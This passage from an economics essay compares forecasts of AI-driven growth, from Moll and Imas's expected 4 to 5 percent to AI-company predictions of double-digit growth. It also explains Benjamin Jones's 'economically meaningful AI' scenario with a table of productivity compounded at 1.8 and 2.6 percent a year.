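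In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively but expect them to affect economic growth with "long and variable lags". They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 percent is more reasonable. People at AI companies often predict much more. Amodei has mentioned 10 to 15 percent a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. Moll and Imas point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

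EIG (2026) finds convincing case studies in which AI raised productivity in particular businesses, but says its effect on the wider economy is not yet known. Current statistics cannot distinguish a long adoption lag from a permanently small effect, because both would look the same in the first few years.

### Economically meaningful AI

AI could matter a great deal without overcoming the double bottleneck. Benjamin Jones's example of "economically meaningful AI" is a rise in productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, which requires only a 1.44-fold speed-up.

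Such a rise would have to come from many fields. An industry with 2 percent of spending could add 0.8 percentage points to overall growth only if its own productivity growth rose by 40 percentage points a year, and its share of spending would shrink as its prices fell. A 1.44-fold speed-up in every field would add the same 0.8 points without a spectacular advance in any of them.

The table shows how productivity would multiply at each rate.

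| Years | At 1.8% a year | At 2.6% a year | Advantage of faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 8% |
| 30 | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 26% |
| 75 | 3.8 times | 6.9 times | 80% |
| 150 | 14.5 times | 47 times | 224% |

After ten years, the 8 percent advantage would be hard to distinguish from the effects of a recession or a change in how statisticians measure output. After 150 years, living standards would be about 50 times today's, compared with roughly 15 times if growth had stayed at its old rate.
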